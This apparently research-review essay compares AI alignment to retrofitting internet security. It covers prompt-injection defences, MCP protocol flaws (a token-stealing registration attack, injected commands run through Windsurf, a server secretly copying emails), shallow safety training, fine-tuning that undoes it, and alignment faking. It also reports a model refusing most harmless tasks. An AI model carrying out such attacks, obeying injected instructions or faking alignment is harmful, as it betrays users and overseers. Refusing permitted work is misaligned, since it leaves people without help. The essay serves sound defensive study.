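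To measure separation, Zverev and colleagues put an unrelated instruction in either the instruction part or the data part of a prompt. A model scored well if it followed the instruction in the instruction part but ignored it in the data part. ASIDE raised the scores by between 12 and 44 percentage points. On four sets of prompt injections, it reduced the average success rates from 14.7 to 4.9 per cent, from 15.3 to 8.8, from 45.6 to 28.1 and from 45 to 36. The models remained about as useful as before, with one exception that the researchers attribute to an unreliable measure.

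The rotation itself seems to make the model less likely to follow injected text. When Zverev and colleagues gave that text normal embeddings and changed nothing else, the model followed it almost twice as often. An earlier method, which added a learned set of numbers to each data token's embedding instead of rotating it, gave little or no protection on average.

A classifier could perfectly distinguish instructions from data in ASIDE's first layer, so the overlap that Pant and colleagues describe had disappeared there. Yet more than a quarter of the attacks still succeeded on two of the four sets. Missing labels are therefore only part of the problem, because a model also has to learn to act on them. A larger model, or one given labels throughout pretraining, might learn this better, but web text does not come with them. Zverev and colleagues also tested only single exchanges, in which it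 is always clear which text is data.

### Whether training is removing the flaw

The best evidence that ordinary training might be enough comes from the models Peters-Gill and colleagues tested without CaMeL. The table shows the share of the 949 attacks that succeeded against each model.

| Model | Without CaMeL | With CaMeL |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% |
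| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The two newest models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, resisted attacks far better than GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which date from 2025. Flash Lite, the weakest model, also resisted most attacks, so ability alone does not explain the differences. It completed only about a quarter of its ordinary tasks, so it may have been too weak to carry out an attacker's instructions. Fable 5 refused 52 of 97 harmless tasks, perhaps because it associated the test with attacks. Its result is also hard to interpret, because an attacker cannot hijack a task that the model refuses to start.

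GPT-5.5's perfect score does not show that it is immune either. With no successes in 949 attempts, the true rate for attacks of this kind could still be as high as 0.4 per cent. The attacks were also fixed in advance, and Peters-Gill and colleagues cite a large test in which people who adapted their attacks had some success against every leading model. Even a low rate can matter when attacks are easy to repeat. If one malicious email in a thousand worked, a criminal who sent it to a million assistants would hijack a thousand of them.

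Training is therefore making attacks much rarer without creating a boundary between trusted and untrusted text. The flaw is in the paradigm itself, because a standard model processes both kinds of text in the same way and relies on learned habits to keep them apart. Premise 4 is right that the boundary is missing, but the solution developers left out was only a partial one. They could have marked the source of every token from the first chatbots onwards, since ASIDE's rotation adds almost no computation, but this would have stopped only some attacks. CaMeL offers a stronger guarantee, but it has to plan a task before reading the untrusted text. Nobody yet knows how to build a model that acts on an email exactly when its user wants it to.

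## Security added to protocols for AI agents

The protocols that connect AI agents to other software are the part of AI most like the early internet. Anthropic released the most widely used one, the Model Context Protocol (MCP), in November 2024 without requiring any check on who was using a tool. MCP's maintainers added a standard login method in March 2025 and have revised the protocol three times since, far faster than routing or email was fixed. But logins are still optional, and the specification still includes a weak method of registering programs. Even a secure protocol would not stop a model from misusing access that its user has granted.

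### How an assistant uses a tool

Suppose Alice asks her assistant to move Thursday's meeting with Bob to three o'clock. Her calendar company runs an *MCP server*, a program that offers tools to AI systems. The assistant's software, called the *client*, gets a list of tools from the server and adds their descriptions to the text the model reads. The model writes a request to use one of them, and the client sends the server a message like this (with some technical fields left out):

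```
{"method": "tools/call",
 "params": {"name": "move_event",
            "arguments": {"event": "Meeting with Bob",
                          "new_time": "Thursday 15:00"}}}
```

The server moves the meeting and returns a confirmation, which the client adds to the model's text. The model can then tell Alice that the meeting has moved.

Without a shared format, developers who wanted to connect 10 assistants to 100 tools might have to write 1,000 connectors. With MCP, they only have to adapt each of the 110 programs once. MCP also has strong network effects, because new tools attract more assistants and vice versa.

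Use of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) grew very quickly. OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, began supporting it in March 2025. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) analysed 177,436 tools that developers had published by February 2026. Bucknall and colleagues take a figure of over 70,000 potential servers from this work, and estimate that the internet took about two decades to connect a similar number of computers. But developers can publish a server's code without anyone running it. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) searched the internet for running servers and confirmed 7,973, but could not detect those on private networks or users' own computers.

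Agents are also increasingly using tools that change something, for example by editing a file or sending an email. Stein found that, measured by downloads, these tools rose from 27 to 65 per cent of use in 16 months. An attacker who gains control of such a tool can make changes as well as read private data.

### Adding a login

MCP began as a way to connect programs on one computer. Like MS-DOS, it became riskier when people used it over a network. Anthropic could have required a login from the start, because OAuth, a standard that lets users give one program access to their account with another, was already more than ten years old. Premise 1 therefore fits MCP better than it fits TCP, whose designers had only immature cryptography.

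The March 2025 revision of the Model Context Protocol added OAuth as an option. When Alice connects her assistant to her calendar, her browser opens the calendar company's login page. She logs in and approves the connection, and the company sends her browser to the assistant's return address with a one-time code. The assistant exchanges the code for an *access token*, which it includes with every later request.

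The calendar company needs the return address, and it needs the assistant's name to show Alice what she is approving. With most OAuth services, developers register these details in advance. This is impractical for MCP, because any assistant may connect to any server. The March revision therefore recommended *dynamic client registration*, in which the assistant registers itself when it first connects.

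A criminal can also register, using the name of Alice's assistant but a return address on the criminal's own server, and then send Alice a link to the calendar company's real login page. If she logs in and approves, the company sends the code to the criminal, who exchanges it for a token and gains access to her calendar. Checking that the return address matches the registered one doesn't prevent this, because the criminal registered that address. This method is insecure by design unless the server restricts who can register or which addresses they can use.

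Zhou and colleagues tested 119 servers that offered dynamic registration and found a flaw in it on 115 of them (96.6 per cent). On 114, anyone could register any return address. The result does not apply to all servers with logins, because fewer than half of the 2,428 servers using OAuth advertised dynamic registration. The researchers also excluded 316 servers with strict company access controls, which were probably better protected than the rest.

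Some of the weaknesses came from OAuth and how companies use it, not from MCP. Zhou and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Philippaerts and colleagues, which found that 97 of 100 OAuth providers left at least one known threat unaddressed.

Zhou and colleagues found that 3,233 of the servers in operation, or 41 per cent, lacked even a login, so anyone could use their tools. Most of those they examined were tests or demonstrations, but one gave access to over 5,000 customer records that a company had meant to keep internal.

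### A better method and an old fallback

In November 2025 the maintainers adopted Client ID Metadata Documents as the preferred alternative to dynamic registration. The assistant's developer publishes a short document containing the assistant's name and permitted return addresses, and the document's web address serves as the assistant's identity. A criminal cannot add a return address to that document without breaking into the developer's website.

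The criminal can still publish a different document that uses the same name, so the login page has to show Alice which website the document came from or block unfamiliar websites. A malicious program on Alice's computer may also be able to impersonate a desktop assistant. A post on the Model Context Protocol blog in August 2025 proposed further checks against this.

The new method also saves work for companies that run servers. Under dynamic registration, the same assistant could create a database entry for every user and every computer. Parecki (2025), who helped write the new standard, called the old method "a massive barrier to enterprise adoption of MCP". Companies therefore have a reason besides security to switch, whereas most domain owners had no such reason to adopt DNSSEC.

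However, the November specification (Model Context Protocol, 2025) kept dynamic registration for compatibility with earlier versions. If the calendar company supports both methods, the criminal can still register through the old one, even if Alice's assistant uses the new one. The company can prevent this by turning off dynamic registration, but then assistants that support only the old method can no longer connect.

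In July 2026, the maintainers formally deprecated dynamic registration, which means that new software should not use it. Model Context Protocol's *Deprecated Features* (2026) gives 28 July 2027 as the earliest date for a revision without it, 28 months after the maintainers introduced it. Removing it from the specification will not turn it off on servers that already use it.

Other revisions have closed narrower gaps. Since June 2025, clients have had to name the server they want a token for, so that a malicious recipe server, for example, cannot get a token that also works on Alice's calendar. The July 2026 revision requires new checks on which login service issued a code. But WorkOS (2026), which sells login software, confirms that authorisation was still optional in September 2026.

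### The dispute over local servers

To start an MCP server on Alice's computer, the client runs a command from a settings file. The two programs then exchange messages through *stdio*, the operating system's standard input and output channels. MCP's official software kits pass the command to the operating system without checking it, so anyone who can edit that file can make the computer run a different command, such as one that sends Alice's private keys to a stranger.

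OX Security's April 2026 report, *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains*, described this behaviour as a design decision, not a coding error, and estimated that up to 200,000 servers were vulnerable. The company's researchers ran commands on six live commercial platforms and got a malicious test entry into nine of the eleven MCP directories they tried. In the coding tool Windsurf, they could use prompt injection to run a command without any action by the user.

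OX Security wanted the official kits to launch only servers described in a verified file, called a *manifest*, or only commands on an approved list. The company said a single change would instantly protect everything built on the kits. Anthropic refused, replying that "we believe that this design does represent a secure default", as quoted in flyingpenguin's *Ox Security Report*. In Anthropic's view, the client has to trust its settings, and each application's developers are responsible for keeping outsiders from changing them.

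The maintainers later clarified this position in the Model Context Protocol security policy, which states that the stdio connection "is not a sandbox". A user who starts a malicious server has already let it run code. ARMO, another security company, noted that Jupyter, a program popular with data scientists, has launched commands from settings files in the same way for about a decade.

The manifest would have been much harder to introduce than OX Security suggested. According to Bucknall and colleagues, it would have broken the way every existing local server starts. Each server's author would have had to publish a manifest, and client makers would have had to enforce the rule. An approved list would have been less disruptive but also less effective. One product in OX Security's report already had such a list, and attackers could bypass it by adding arguments to a permitted command.

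A client has to run some command to start a local server, as Anthropic says, but the attacks on live platforms show that many developers let outsiders influence that command. Stephen Kent defended TCP similarly, replying to Bellovin that it had never guaranteed unpredictable starting numbers. Anthropic and Kent were right about who made the mistake, but their replies don't protect users from it.

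MCP's maintainers chose a smaller fix for some cases. Cantina reports that clients offering one-click installation of local servers must show the exact command, warn that it may be dangerous and get the user's approval. This helps a careful user installing a server, but not someone using a website that lets strangers change its settings.

### Whether MCP has a security deficit

Bucknall and colleagues argue that MCP could repeat the internet's history because its network effects will make each repair harder to coordinate. They cite the survival of dynamic registration as an early example. They also say they "do not empirically establish any existing security deficit in MCP", and call for studies that would.

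Zhou and colleagues show that many servers are insecure now, but not that repair is becoming harder, which the argument also requires. To test that, researchers would have to survey servers repeatedly and measure how long they take to adopt each new protection.

Bucknall and colleagues suggest three measures based on how HTTPS spread. Free automated tools could scan and certify servers, as Let's Encrypt did for website certificates. MCP's official software could warn users when an agent connects to an uncertified server, as browsers do for unencrypted pages. Large companies or government agencies could also require certification for critical servers. They accept that none of these measures will help until someone defines the protections technically.

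Certifying an MCP server is harder than certifying a website, because a useful certificate would have to cover what the server does as well as who controls it, and what the server does can change. Bucknall and colleagues describe an unofficial server for the email service Postmark that was harmless for 15 versions, so a scan of any of them would have found nothing wrong. Its developer then added code that secretly copied users' emails to an outside address.

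### How quickly MCP can change

The strongest evidence against the comparison with the internet is how often MCP has changed. The July 2026 revision was its fourth in less than two years, and it deliberately broke compatibility with earlier versions. Those versions began each connection with a handshake, after which a remote server could give the client a session ID to include in later requests. The new version drops both so that any of a company's servers can answer any request. According to the Model Context Protocol (2026) release notes, official software development kits for four programming languages supported the new version on the day of release, and those kits were already being downloaded nearly half a billion times a month. Amazon, Cloudflare, Google and Microsoft all endorsed the change.

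This is impressive compared with IPv6, but the incentives were different. Developers had asked for the July change because it made large services easier to run, so adopters benefited directly. The same revision left dynamic registration working for at least another year. In March 2025 the maintainers replaced an older method of connecting to remote servers, but it was still awaiting removal 16 months later. Servers also have to adopt a specification after it is published, and the release notes do not report how many have moved to the new version.

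MCP's maintainers can act quickly partly because there are few of them. Two lead maintainers, appointed for life, have the final say, and six core maintainers make most technical decisions. In December 2025 Anthropic donated MCP to the Agentic AI Foundation. Eight companies, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, hold nearly all the seats on the foundation's governing board. At the IETF, by contrast, anyone can take part, and a committee of randomly selected contributors appoints most of the leaders.

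Bucknall and colleagues worry that MCP's leaders could favour their employers or refuse security measures that do not suit them, and that other contributors cannot remove the leaders. They do not accuse anyone of doing this, and they accept that concentrated power might make MCP easier to secure.

The maintainers can't force anyone to update a server, but the largest companies could make updating much easier. If their assistants all stopped using dynamic registration, most servers could turn it off without losing many users. Browser makers used similar power to spread HTTPS, and Google and Yahoo used it to spread email authentication.

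Bucknall and colleagues say that we should expect securing agent protocols to be at least as hard as securing the internet. MCP's record so far does not support this. Its maintainers added a login within months and began replacing a bad registration method eight months after introducing it, while BGP still has no widely used protection against forged paths. MCP could become harder to change as more companies depend on it. The maintainers' new policy of waiting at least twelve months before removing a deprecated feature sensibly gives those companies time to adapt, but it also slows repairs.

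### Protocol security and alignment

A secure protocol and an aligned model protect Alice from different things. Suppose her assistant connects to the real calendar server with a valid token, then reads an email in which a stranger has hidden an instruction to delete all her meetings. If the model obeys, the server receives an authorised request and carries it out. OAuth lets the server check that Alice gave the assistant access, but not that she wanted this particular deletion. If a criminal steals her token, they can send requests straight to the server, however well her assistant's model behaves.

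Better protocols can still limit the harm a model does. A token that only lets the assistant read the calendar would prevent the deletion, and a server can request Alice's confirmation before deleting anything. The July 2026 revision made it easier for many remote servers to support such confirmations. A weak protocol can also make a model's mistakes worse, as in the attack on Windsurf, where an injected instruction led to a command running on the user's computer.

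MCP's revisions show that competing AI companies can agree on a change to shared software and release it within months. This is encouraging for alignment properties that depend partly on a common format, such as labels showing where each piece of text came from. It is much weaker evidence about properties that depend on training. For example, MCP servers have been able to label tools as read-only or destructive since March 2025, but the label does not make a model more careful with destructive tools, and a malicious server can label its tools falsely.

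## Building alignment in during pretraining or adding it afterwards

Aligning a model in post-training is only loosely comparable to retrofitting security onto an insecure computer system. Ordinary safety training often changes little beyond the opening words of a model's answers, and later training on harmless material can undo part of it. But a few hundred better examples can extend its effect well past those opening words, and in one experiment, adding text about well-behaved AI only at the end of pretraining worked almost as well as including it throughout. The clearest advantage of acting early is that it can keep dangerous knowledge out of a model altogether.

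If safety fine-tuning is like adding security to BGP, as Williams-King and colleagues suggest, then alignment added in post-training should be shallower, easier to undo or more expensive than the same property introduced in pretraining. The ideal test would give two models the same safety examples, early in training for one and late for the other, and change nothing else. None of the main experiments quite does this, because the model that gets safety data earlier usually gets more of it.

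### Safety data throughout pretraining

The first experiments strongly favoured starting early. In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (2023), Korbak, Shi and colleagues trained small models of 124 million parameters on 3.3 billion tokens to avoid offensive language, personal information such as phone numbers, and badly formatted Python code. Automatic scorers took the place of human judges. In the method that worked best overall, software put a "good" or "bad" marker before each sentence or line of code. The model learned from both kinds of text, and the researchers then began every output with the "good" marker. This cut the average toxicity score from 0.0141 to 0.0011.

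Other models got ordinary text for the first half or the first nine-tenths of their training, and feedback only after that. On personal information, where lower scores are better, models with feedback throughout scored 0.0013, compared with 0.0018 for those with feedback in the second half and 0.0023 for those with feedback in the last tenth. An automated attacker needed ten rounds to push a model trained with feedback throughout to a score that a late-trained one reached after one round.

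However, the model that received feedback throughout training got ten times as much as the model that received it only in the last tenth. Korbak and colleagues concluded that alignment depends closely on the quantity of feedback. They also left out reinforcement learning, in which a model earns rewards for good answers, because their attempts at it did not produce competitive results. AI companies rely heavily on that method, so the experiment did not compare early training with the strongest form of late training.

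In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) tried a similar idea on models with 1.7 billion parameters. They scored web text for harmfulness and used another model to rewrite the harmful passages. The milder ones became explanations that put the material in context. The worst became conversations in which somebody refuses a harmful request, or lessons about why the request is wrong.

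All the models then went through safety fine-tuning, after which they refused most harmful requests. The differences appeared when the researchers fine-tuned them again, on school mathematics problems that had nothing to do with safety. The model with ordinary pretraining then complied with 38.8 per cent of harmful requests. Adding the rewritten explanations to pretraining reduced the rate to 33.6 per cent, adding the refusals reduced it to 25.1 per cent, and adding the moral lessons reduced it to 20 per cent.

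Maini and colleagues inserted a warning tag at random points in harmful passages during pretraining. When the finished model wrote an answer, software compared several possible continuations and dropped the half most likely to lead to the tag. This reduced the model's compliance with harmful requests to 8.4 per cent, while a model that learned the tag only in fine-tuning still complied with about 30 per cent.

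Maini and colleagues describe the second model as having standard pretraining, so it may have missed the 100 billion tokens of rewritten text as well as the early tags. The experiment is good evidence that a large amount of safety data in pretraining makes a model's good behaviour last longer, but it doesn't show how much of the benefit comes from introducing the data early.

### Keeping knowledge out of a model

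A simpler approach is to delete harmful text before training. But when Maini and colleagues trained a model on only the safest text, it complied with 43.8 per cent of harmful requests after the mathematics fine-tuning, more than the model trained on unfiltered text did. They suspect that the model had not learned how to respond to harmful material because it had never seen any.

Filtering works much better when the aim is to remove specific knowledge. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed documents related to biological threats, then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens. They used a list of keywords to flag documents, and in one version a small classifier then checked some of those flagged. The strictest filter removed about 8 per cent of the pretraining documents. Filtering took less than 1 per cent of the computation needed for training,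 and they saw no loss of ability on unrelated subjects.

The researchers then tried to restore the missing knowledge by training the models further on the removed subject. The filtered models resisted up to 300 million tokens of such text, over ten times as much as the best post-training safeguards withstood. Even training on harmless encyclopedia text quickly disabled those safeguards, but it had no effect on the filtered models.

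This experiment fits the retrofit comparison best. Post-training tends to hide knowledge that the model still has, so a little more training can bring it back. Filtering knowledge out of the pretraining data limits what a model can do, but it does not align the model with its users' intentions. When O'Brien and colleagues included a relevant scientific abstract with each question, the filtered models answered well. An assistant that can search the web might find the missing information in the same way. One post-training safeguard did block the use of supplied information, so filtering and that safeguard worked best together. However, no combination withstood further training and supplied information at once.

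O'Brien and colleagues suggest why filtering works for knowledge but not for behaviour. Precise scientific facts appear in few documents, and a model trained without them can't easily work the facts out. A tendency to be rude or to obey harmful requests doesn't depend on precise knowledge. A model may even need examples of bad behaviour to learn to avoid it.

Safe facts can also combine into something unsafe. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) tested this in an artificial medical world with an exact definition of safety, and found that models trained only on safe text could still reason their way to unsafe outputs. The paper proposes inserting short reflections about safety throughout the pretraining text so that the model learns to check its own reasoning.

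Filtering also has a drawback, because the biology it removes can help someone develop a vaccine. In Korbak and colleagues' experiments, filtering reduced general ability more than any other method on two of the three tasks.

### Changing when the safety data appears

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, asked whether models behave badly partly because their training data contains so much text about AI behaving badly. They wrote 4,174 questions that each offer an AI a good and a bad choice. In one, an AI designing its successor can make it loyal to the developers' goals or to the AI's own. The researchers trained four models with 6.9 billion parameters on about 550 billion tokens. One was trained on ordinary web text, and another on web text with most discussion of AI removed. The last two were trained on ordinary text plus about 1 per cent of invented documents,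 such as news articles and stories, in which AI systems faced similar situations. The AI systems in these documents made bad choices for one model and good choices for the other.

The table shows how often each model chose the bad option before post-training. The invented documents covered the situations in the first set of questions but not those in the second.

| Pretraining text | Situations covered by the documents | Other situations |
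|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Added documents about badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% |
| Added documents about well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples helped far more than removing bad ones, and the effect carried over to situations the documents had not covered. It also persisted after post-training. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on good examples chose badly 9 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for the model with ordinary pretraining. Surprisingly, the model trained on extra stories about bad AI also did better than the ordinary one, perhaps because post-training can more easily correct behaviour that a model represents clearly.

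Tice and colleagues next changed when the good examples appeared. One model trained on them throughout pretraining. Another trained on them only in a final stage of one billion tokens, after about 550 billion tokens of other text. After post-training, the first chose the bad option 13.2 per cent of the time and the second 15.2 per cent. The early model did only slightly better, although it had trained on about ten times as many of the invented documents.

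That final stage was shorter than post-training and came immediately before it, so the invented documents may have succeeded more because of their content than their timing. The safety examples in post-training were mostly about refusing dangerous or offensive requests from users, whereas the test was about deception and seeking power. A fairer test of post-training would have used safety examples about the same situations.

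*When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026), the most direct study of timing, found no single best moment to start. It reused Maini and colleagues' rewritten text and warning tags on models of the same size. One model received this safety material from the beginning, one after 20 per cent of the 600 billion training tokens, one after 60 per cent, and a fourth never received it. The models trained only on safe text until the material was introduced.

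When the models generated answers normally, the safest were usually those whose safety training began 20 or 60 per cent of the way through pretraining. After fine-tuning on mathematics, starting at about 20 per cent was best. But when software used the warning tags to steer the answers, starting at the beginning of pretraining was usually best. Starting then also made safe and harmful text easiest to distinguish using the models' internal representations, which may explain why the tags worked better.

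Sam and colleagues acknowledge that models with earlier starts saw more safety data. Even so, those models were not reliably safer than the ones that started later. The team suspects that a model benefits from learning general language before it learns about safety. However, even the latest start left 240 billion tokens of pretraining, so "late" in this experiment is still far earlier than post-training.

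The experiment also shows a drawback of leaving harmful subjects out completely. The model trained only on safe text answered 6 per cent of trivia questions correctly, compared with 12.7 per cent for the model whose training included rewritten harmful text from the beginning.

Another experiment gives more support to starting early. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) compared models that read text about a desired character from the first token with models that read it only in *midtraining*, a stage between general pretraining and post-training. It also varied the share of safety examples in post-training from 0 to 60 per cent. The models that started at the first token did best on tests of values at every share. Resistance to *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to get past a model's safety training, depended much more on post-training. It improved sharply with the first safety examples, but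 only modestly above a 5 per cent share.

This conflicts with the near tie that Tice and colleagues found, though differences in the text or the tests could explain the conflict. The best time to add a property may also depend on the property. Broad values seem to benefit from pretraining, while refusing a disguised request seems to be a skill that a model can learn late in training.

Researchers also don't know how long the benefits last in realistic training. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) describes mixed results from other researchers. In one study, the benefits of midtraining persisted through reinforcement learning. In another, they tended to disappear when the model learned to reason at length, and midtraining brought no clear improvement on more realistic tests. Tice and colleagues used neither reinforcement learning nor training in long reasoning, though both are common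 at leading companies.

### How deep safety training goes

Suppose someone sends a model a harmful request. The probability that it writes a particular harmful answer is

P(answer) = P(first word) × P(rest, given the first word)

If the two factors are 0.5 and 0.9, the probability is 0.45. If safety training reduced the first factor to 0.001 and left the second unchanged, the probability would fall to 0.0009, and the model would look very safe. But if anything gets it past the first word, the probability of a harmful answer is still 0.9.

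*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) found that real safety training works much like this. Meta's Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96 per cent of its answers to harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". Before safety training, the same model gave harmful answers to 68.6 per cent of such requests. Starting its answers with "I apologize, but I cannot" reduced that to 2.1 per cent. Post-training can therefore make a model look safe by teaching it little more than how to begin its answers.

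To check whether it had done so, they compared the two models' predictions for each successive token in a set of harmful answers. The predictions differed greatly for the first few tokens and much less after that. When an answer already began with five harmful tokens, the safety-trained model went on to produce harmful content 42.1 per cent of the time.

This supports the prediction that late alignment is shallow, but Qi and colleagues also found a remedy that can be applied late. They fine-tuned the finished model on 256 examples in which an answer starts harmfully and then turns into a refusal, along with harmless requests to preserve its usefulness. This reduced the 42.1 per cent figure to 2.8 per cent. In a standard comparison with an older model, judges preferred the fine-tuned model's answers 49.5 per cent of the time, down from 51.8 per cent before the fine-tuning. Someone who deliberately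 fine-tuned the improved model on harmful material could still undo its safety training.

The original training was shallow because people write refusals from the start of an answer, so the model had never practised stopping halfway through a harmful one. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) got a similar improvement by presenting post-training examples in stages. On the researchers' scale, this reduced the likelihood of unsafe text between the 20th and 100th tokens of an answer 2.7 times as much as standard training did, averaged over three models.

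Ordinary safety training may also teach a model more than its answers show. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) examined models partway through harmful answers. When the researchers inserted the tokens that normally mark the start of an assistant's turn, the models' activations at those tokens clearly distinguished harmful answers from safe ones. The signal grew stronger as the harmful answer got longer. The models seem to have detected the harm without acting on it, which may be easier to fix than a failure to detect it.

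### Whether models drift back

Retrofits to C stay in place once a developer has compiled them into a program. A model's weights can change every time somebody trains it further, and Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, argue that this tends to pull the model back towards its pretrained behaviour. They call the tendency *elasticity* and compare it to two springs joined end to end. The same force stretches the weaker spring further. By analogy, when new training disturbs a model,

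change in fit to a dataset ∝ 1 / size of the dataset

If the pretraining data is 1,000 times as large as the safety data, the disturbance affects what the model learned from the safety data 1,000 times as much as it affects what the model learned from the pretraining data.

To test this, Ji and colleagues fine-tuned two models, with 2 and 7 billion parameters, on between 1,000 and 10,000 safe answers and then on up to 2,000 unsafe ones. The models trained on more safe answers behaved better at first, but their scores fell faster during the unsafe fine-tuning and ended up lower. In other tests, the initial fall was steeper for larger models and for those with more pretraining data. If this continued at larger scales, alignment added after pretraining would become more fragile as models grew.

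An important weakness of the mathematical argument is that it treats the model as if it learned from all its data at once, whereas a real model is trained on the data in order, and later text can have a larger effect. Tice and colleagues found this effect before post-training: invented documents changed a model's choices most when they came last, although there were far fewer of them. The fine-tuning experiment is also ambiguous, because unsafe examples would make a model less safe even if pretraining exerted no pull. Ji and colleagues' best evidence for a pull is that the decline slowed as the models approached their original behaviour. They tested models of up to 13 billion parameters and did not track elasticity through a full course of pretraining and alignment.

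Whatever causes the drift, developers can limit it while they control the training. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* found that further training on chemistry texts worsened models' values and their resistance to jailbreaks, including in models that had read about the desired character from the first token. Mixing in 5 per cent safety data restored both in every model. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) found that some training examples cause much more drift than others, especially those that differ most from what the aligned model would have written. A developer could therefore screen new data for such examples.

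Qi and colleagues protected the opening words of the model's answers by limiting how far fine-tuning could change its predictions for the first five tokens. Ordinary fine-tuning to summarise conversations raised Llama's rate of harmful answers in tests from 1.5 to 23.4 per cent. With the limit, the rate rose only to 3.2 per cent, and the summaries were almost as good. A company can impose this limit on customers who fine-tune its model on the company's own servers, but not on people who download the weights and fine-tune the model themselves.

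A capable model might recognise that it is in training and pretend to share its developers' goals in order to keep its own. Protocols such as BGP have no goals to protect, so their history offers no equivalent. Starting alignment during pretraining may reduce this risk by bringing the model close to the intended values before post-training, so that it is less likely to acquire a bad goal early in post-training and then protect it. Tice and colleagues suggest this as a reason for their approach but did not test it, and their models were too weak to show such behaviour.

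### Why developers still rely on late training

The third prediction, that adding alignment later costs more, is mostly wrong. Each of Tice and colleagues' pretraining runs took about 20,000 hours of computing time on an H100, a powerful AI chip, for a model far smaller than the leading ones. They could not afford to repeat the runs to see how much the results varied by chance. Qi and colleagues, by contrast, improved a finished model with 256 safety examples. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says that changes to pretraining data can create strong safeguards, but warns that the experiments can be expensive and error-prone, with slow feedback.

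Slow feedback in pretraining matters because developers often discover what they want from a model only after testing it. If they build a mistaken idea of good behaviour into pretraining, they may have to repeat the most expensive stage to remove it. In post-training they can change the examples and try again. The main exception is dangerous knowledge, which is better removed during pretraining because filtering the data adds little to the cost and no later method has matched its durability.

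Most of the aligned behaviour of deployed models still comes from post-training, according to both Sam and colleagues and *Beyond Safe Data*. In Qi and colleagues' tests without any attack, safety training reduced the rate of harmful answers from 68.6 per cent to zero for Llama, and from 85.4 to 2.1 per cent for Google's Gemma. Training models to rank instructions, which made prompt injection much less successful, also happens during post-training.

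Nobody has published a comparable test of early alignment on a leading model. Korbak, Maini, O'Brien, Tice and Sam, each with colleagues, ran their pretraining experiments on models with 124 million to 6.9 billion parameters. O'Brien and colleagues note that several leading companies have mentioned filtering harmful text out of their pretraining data, but that none has said precisely what it removed or how well this worked. Early methods might become more valuable in larger models, as Ji and colleagues' results suggest, or the far more extensive post-training of those models might cancel out the methods' effects.

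The loss of ability also needs testing at larger scales. The documents Tice and colleagues added lowered average scores on seven standard tests by 2 to 4 percentage points. The researchers think better mixtures of text could avoid most of this loss, but a company competing for customers would want evidence of that before adopting the method.

### Two meanings of "early"

All these experiments test acting early in the training of one model, whereas the history of the internet shows the importance of acting early in the life of a foundation, before other people depend on it. A company that adds safety text to the first day of pretraining in 2035 would be acting early in that model's training, but might be very late if many people already depend on the technology. The developers who first trained chatbots to refuse harmful requests did so late in the models' training, but before many people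 depended on chatbots.

The barriers are different too, because nobody else depends on a model before its release. If a company decides halfway through training that it should have used different data, it can start again without anyone's permission. It loses money and time, but doesn't face the coordination problem that stopped networks from adopting BGPsec. It can also release the model and use the better data in the next one, whereas TCP/IP's designers couldn't start again every year.

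A model with downloadable weights is harder to correct than one that runs only on its developer's servers. Once people have copied it, the developer can't recall the copies or make anyone install an improved version, and anyone with a copy can train it further. For these models, the two meanings of "early" partly overlap, because the developer must add any lasting protection before release. This is why O'Brien and colleagues concentrated on them, and why durable protection is more valuable in them.

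Acting early in the paradigm's history would matter more if an alignment property required a change across the whole industry. One possible example is labels showing where each piece of web text came from. A company could label its own pretraining data at great expense, but this would cost much less if websites published the labels in a common format. Persuading millions of websites to do so would be a coordination problem like those of DNSSEC and email, no matter how early in pretraining the labels were used.

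## Whether AI systems are as hard to change as the internet

Premise 5, that AI shares the conditions that made older designs hard to change, is mostly wrong about individual models and closer to right about the paradigm behind them. A company can replace a model on its own servers within months without anyone's permission, whereas network operators have spent decades trying to secure BGP, the internet's routing protocol. But nobody can recall a model that people have downloaded, and a company can repair only the failures it notices. Some failures might do harm that no repair could undo.

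### Comparing the conditions

The older repairs were slowest where many parties had to act, deployed equipment or code lasted for years, new versions had to work with old ones, failures were hard to see, and the people who paid for a repair were not the ones it protected. The table applies these conditions to AI, with separate rows for models that run on their developer's servers and models with downloadable weights because the two differ so much.

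| Foundation | Who must act | How long deployed units last | Must old versions still work? | How visible failure is | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routing | Every network on the route, to stop forged paths with signatures | Years | Yes, networks must still accept unsigned routes | Outages are obvious, but interception may not be | Operators pay, and much of the benefit goes to other networks |
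| Email | Domain owners and receiving providers | Years | Yes, servers must still accept unencrypted mail | A forged message can look genuine | Senders pay for setup, and victims of fraud bear the losses |
| C | Each program's owner | Often decades | Usually, because other programs depend on them | Flaws can stay hidden for years | Software makers pay, and users bear much of the harm |
| Agent protocols | A few maintainers, then thousands of developers | Months or years | Yes, for at least a year after deprecation | Scans can find missing logins but not every misuse | Developers pay, and users bear much of the harm |
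| Models on the developer's servers | One company | Usually months | For a while, because customers rely on them | Tests can miss failures | The developer pays, and users and outsiders bear much of the harm |
| Models with downloadable weights | Everyone who has a copy | Indefinitely | Nobody can switch off old copies | The developer may never see how people use them | The developer pays, and outsiders bear much of the harm |

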